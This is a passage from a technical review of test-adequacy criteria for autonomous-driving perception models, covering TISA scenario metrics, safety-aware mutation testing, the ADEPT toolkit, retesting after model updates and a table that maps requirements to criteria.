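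Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, therefore measure the adequacy of driving scenarios instead of images. Their metrics, called TISA (Test suite Instance Space Adequacy), describe each simulated scenario by features such as speed, distance and the number of turns. The method selects the features that best predict whether the car fails, and uses them to place all the scenarios on a two-dimensional map on which failures and passes lie apart as far as possible. It then calculates three values:

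- The area that all the scenarios occupy measures the variety of the suite.
- The area in which failures outnumber passes measures the variety of the failures.
- Coverage is the occupied area as a percentage of the area that realistic combinations of features could occupy.

Neelofar and Aleti tested the metrics on 28,964 scenarios for the driving system Baidu Apollo and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. From each collection they drew 30 suites of 2,500 scenarios, with failure rates between 5% and 75%. The area of the failures correlated strongly with the number of failures in both collections. Coverage had a moderate correlation that was not statistically significant, and the total area had almost none.

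The strong result is less impressive because the two numbers are linked by definition. A suite with more failures will usually have a larger area in which failures outnumber passes. The team also has to run all the scenarios before it can calculate that area. The two metrics that could have indicated a suite's quality independently of its failures didn't reliably do so. The map may still help a team see which kinds of scenario it has neglected, but only for features that somebody recorded, so it won't show a lack of foggy scenarios if fog isn't one of those features.

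Mutation testing can also work at the vehicle level. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes leaving the detector unchanged and altering the messages it sends to the rest of the system. A mutant might delete a detected pedestrian for one second. In that second, a car could travel 16 metres, so the deletion could cause a collision in one scenario and make no difference in another.

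Shin distinguishes between weakly and strongly killing such a mutant. A scenario kills it weakly if the steering, throttle or braking changes but the car remains safe, and strongly if the car breaks a safety rule it would otherwise have kept. The test suite is adequate once it has strongly killed every mutant that can affect the car's behaviour. The mutants come from a hazard analysis, so each represents a way a failure between components could lead to an accident.

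This approach could help a developer decide which misses are dangerous. If deleting a pedestrian for a tenth of a second never matters but deleting one for half a second does, the detector's target should concern sequences of missed images.

The proposal has a serious weakness, however, because Shin treats a mutant as harmless and leaves it out of the score if it doesn't change the car's controls in any scenario in the suite. If a suite has no pedestrians, a mutant that deletes pedestrians would be left out, and the suite could still look adequate. Judging harmlessness with a separate, much broader set of scenarios would reduce the problem. The paper reports no experiments. Shin also lists open questions, including whether tests that kill simple mutants detect real faults and how to handle simulators that give different results on repeated runs.

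### Tools for practitioners

A criterion also has to run on the developer's own model. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews by You and colleagues with people who build neural networks in industry. The practitioners found it hard to choose between criteria and to use the existing tools. Each tool had its own workflow and fitted poorly with the others, and some criteria had no public implementation.

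ADEPT is a toolkit that runs several families of criteria through one command. It includes:

- neuron coverage and the *k*-multisection, boundary, strong activation and top-*k* criteria,
- the likelihood-based and distance-based versions of surprise adequacy,
- input distribution coverage, for which the user must supply a trained autoencoder,
- decision boundary coverage, and
- mutation scores for changes made before or after training.

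The toolkit stores intermediate results, such as neuron ranges and mutants, so a team can score another test suite without recalculating them. It makes the criteria easier to run and compare, but the paper doesn't test whether high scores are linked to faults.

ADEPT is of limited use for detectors so far. It accepts only Keras models and NumPy arrays, and SMIRK's detector uses PyTorch, so a team would first have to convert it. Kao and colleagues don't describe how to handle bounding boxes or missed objects. ADEPT's list of criteria also leaves out geometric diversity, neural coverage (NLC) and the Mahalanobis version of surprise.

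### Retesting after a model update

Developers retrain detectors regularly, and each update invalidates part of the evidence. A team has to recalculate every score that depends on the trained model's activations, boundaries or mutants, and fit TEASMA's curve again. Coverage of the operational design domain doesn't change, because it describes the images. Input distribution coverage and geometric diversity also stay the same, as long as the team keeps the same encoder.

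A team also has to measure the failure rate again after updating the model. If it retrains the model on the failures it found and reruns the same tests, passing them all no longer supports the 3/n bound, because the model has been fitted to those tests. The team needs new encounters that were not used in the update. It should also compare the old and new models under each condition, because retraining can fix some detections and break others, as the metamorphic tests on COCO images showed.

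Running every test in a simulator after every update takes a lot of computation. *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali's 2025/2026 doctoral thesis, groups similar road sections by their shape and by how the car behaved on them, then selects and ranks tests from the groups. For two lane-keeping models, this reduced testing effort by up to 89% and kept most of the scenarios that caused failures. Rankings based on one model were only partly useful for the other. A reduced suite is therefore reasonable for quick checks during development, but not for a release, because it misses some failures. An update that changes the model's design may also make the old selection unreliable.

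### Requirements and the criteria that meet them

The table lists what a developer needs to defend the original claim, and the family of criteria that comes closest to providing it.

| Requirement | Family that meets it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify missing conditions in terms that a team can act on | Coverage of the operational design domain | Misses any condition that nobody has listed |
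| Take account of exposure and harm | Coverage of the operational design domain, with weights | The weights need traffic and accident data, and a judgement about harm |
| Support a numerical limit on the miss rate | None | Needs a large random sample of independent, labelled encounters |
| Include objects for which the detector returns no box | Coverage of the operational design domain, counted over labelled objects | Needs complete labels |
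| Find unusual images outside the listed conditions | Surprise adequacy, possibly with geometric diversity | Untested on detectors for this purpose, and small objects may have little effect on the score |
| Show that the suite can distinguish a good detector from a worse one | Mutation score, counted by object and class | Expensive, and mutants only partly resemble real faults |
| Show which misses lead to accidents | Safety-aware mutation of driving scenarios | A proposal without experiments |
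| Stay valid after a model update | Coverage of the operational design domain, input distribution coverage and geometric diversity | The miss rate still has to be measured again |
| Run without labels or much computing time | Neuron-counting criteria and the Mahalanobis version of surprise | Neuron counts have shown no reliable link to a detector's failures |
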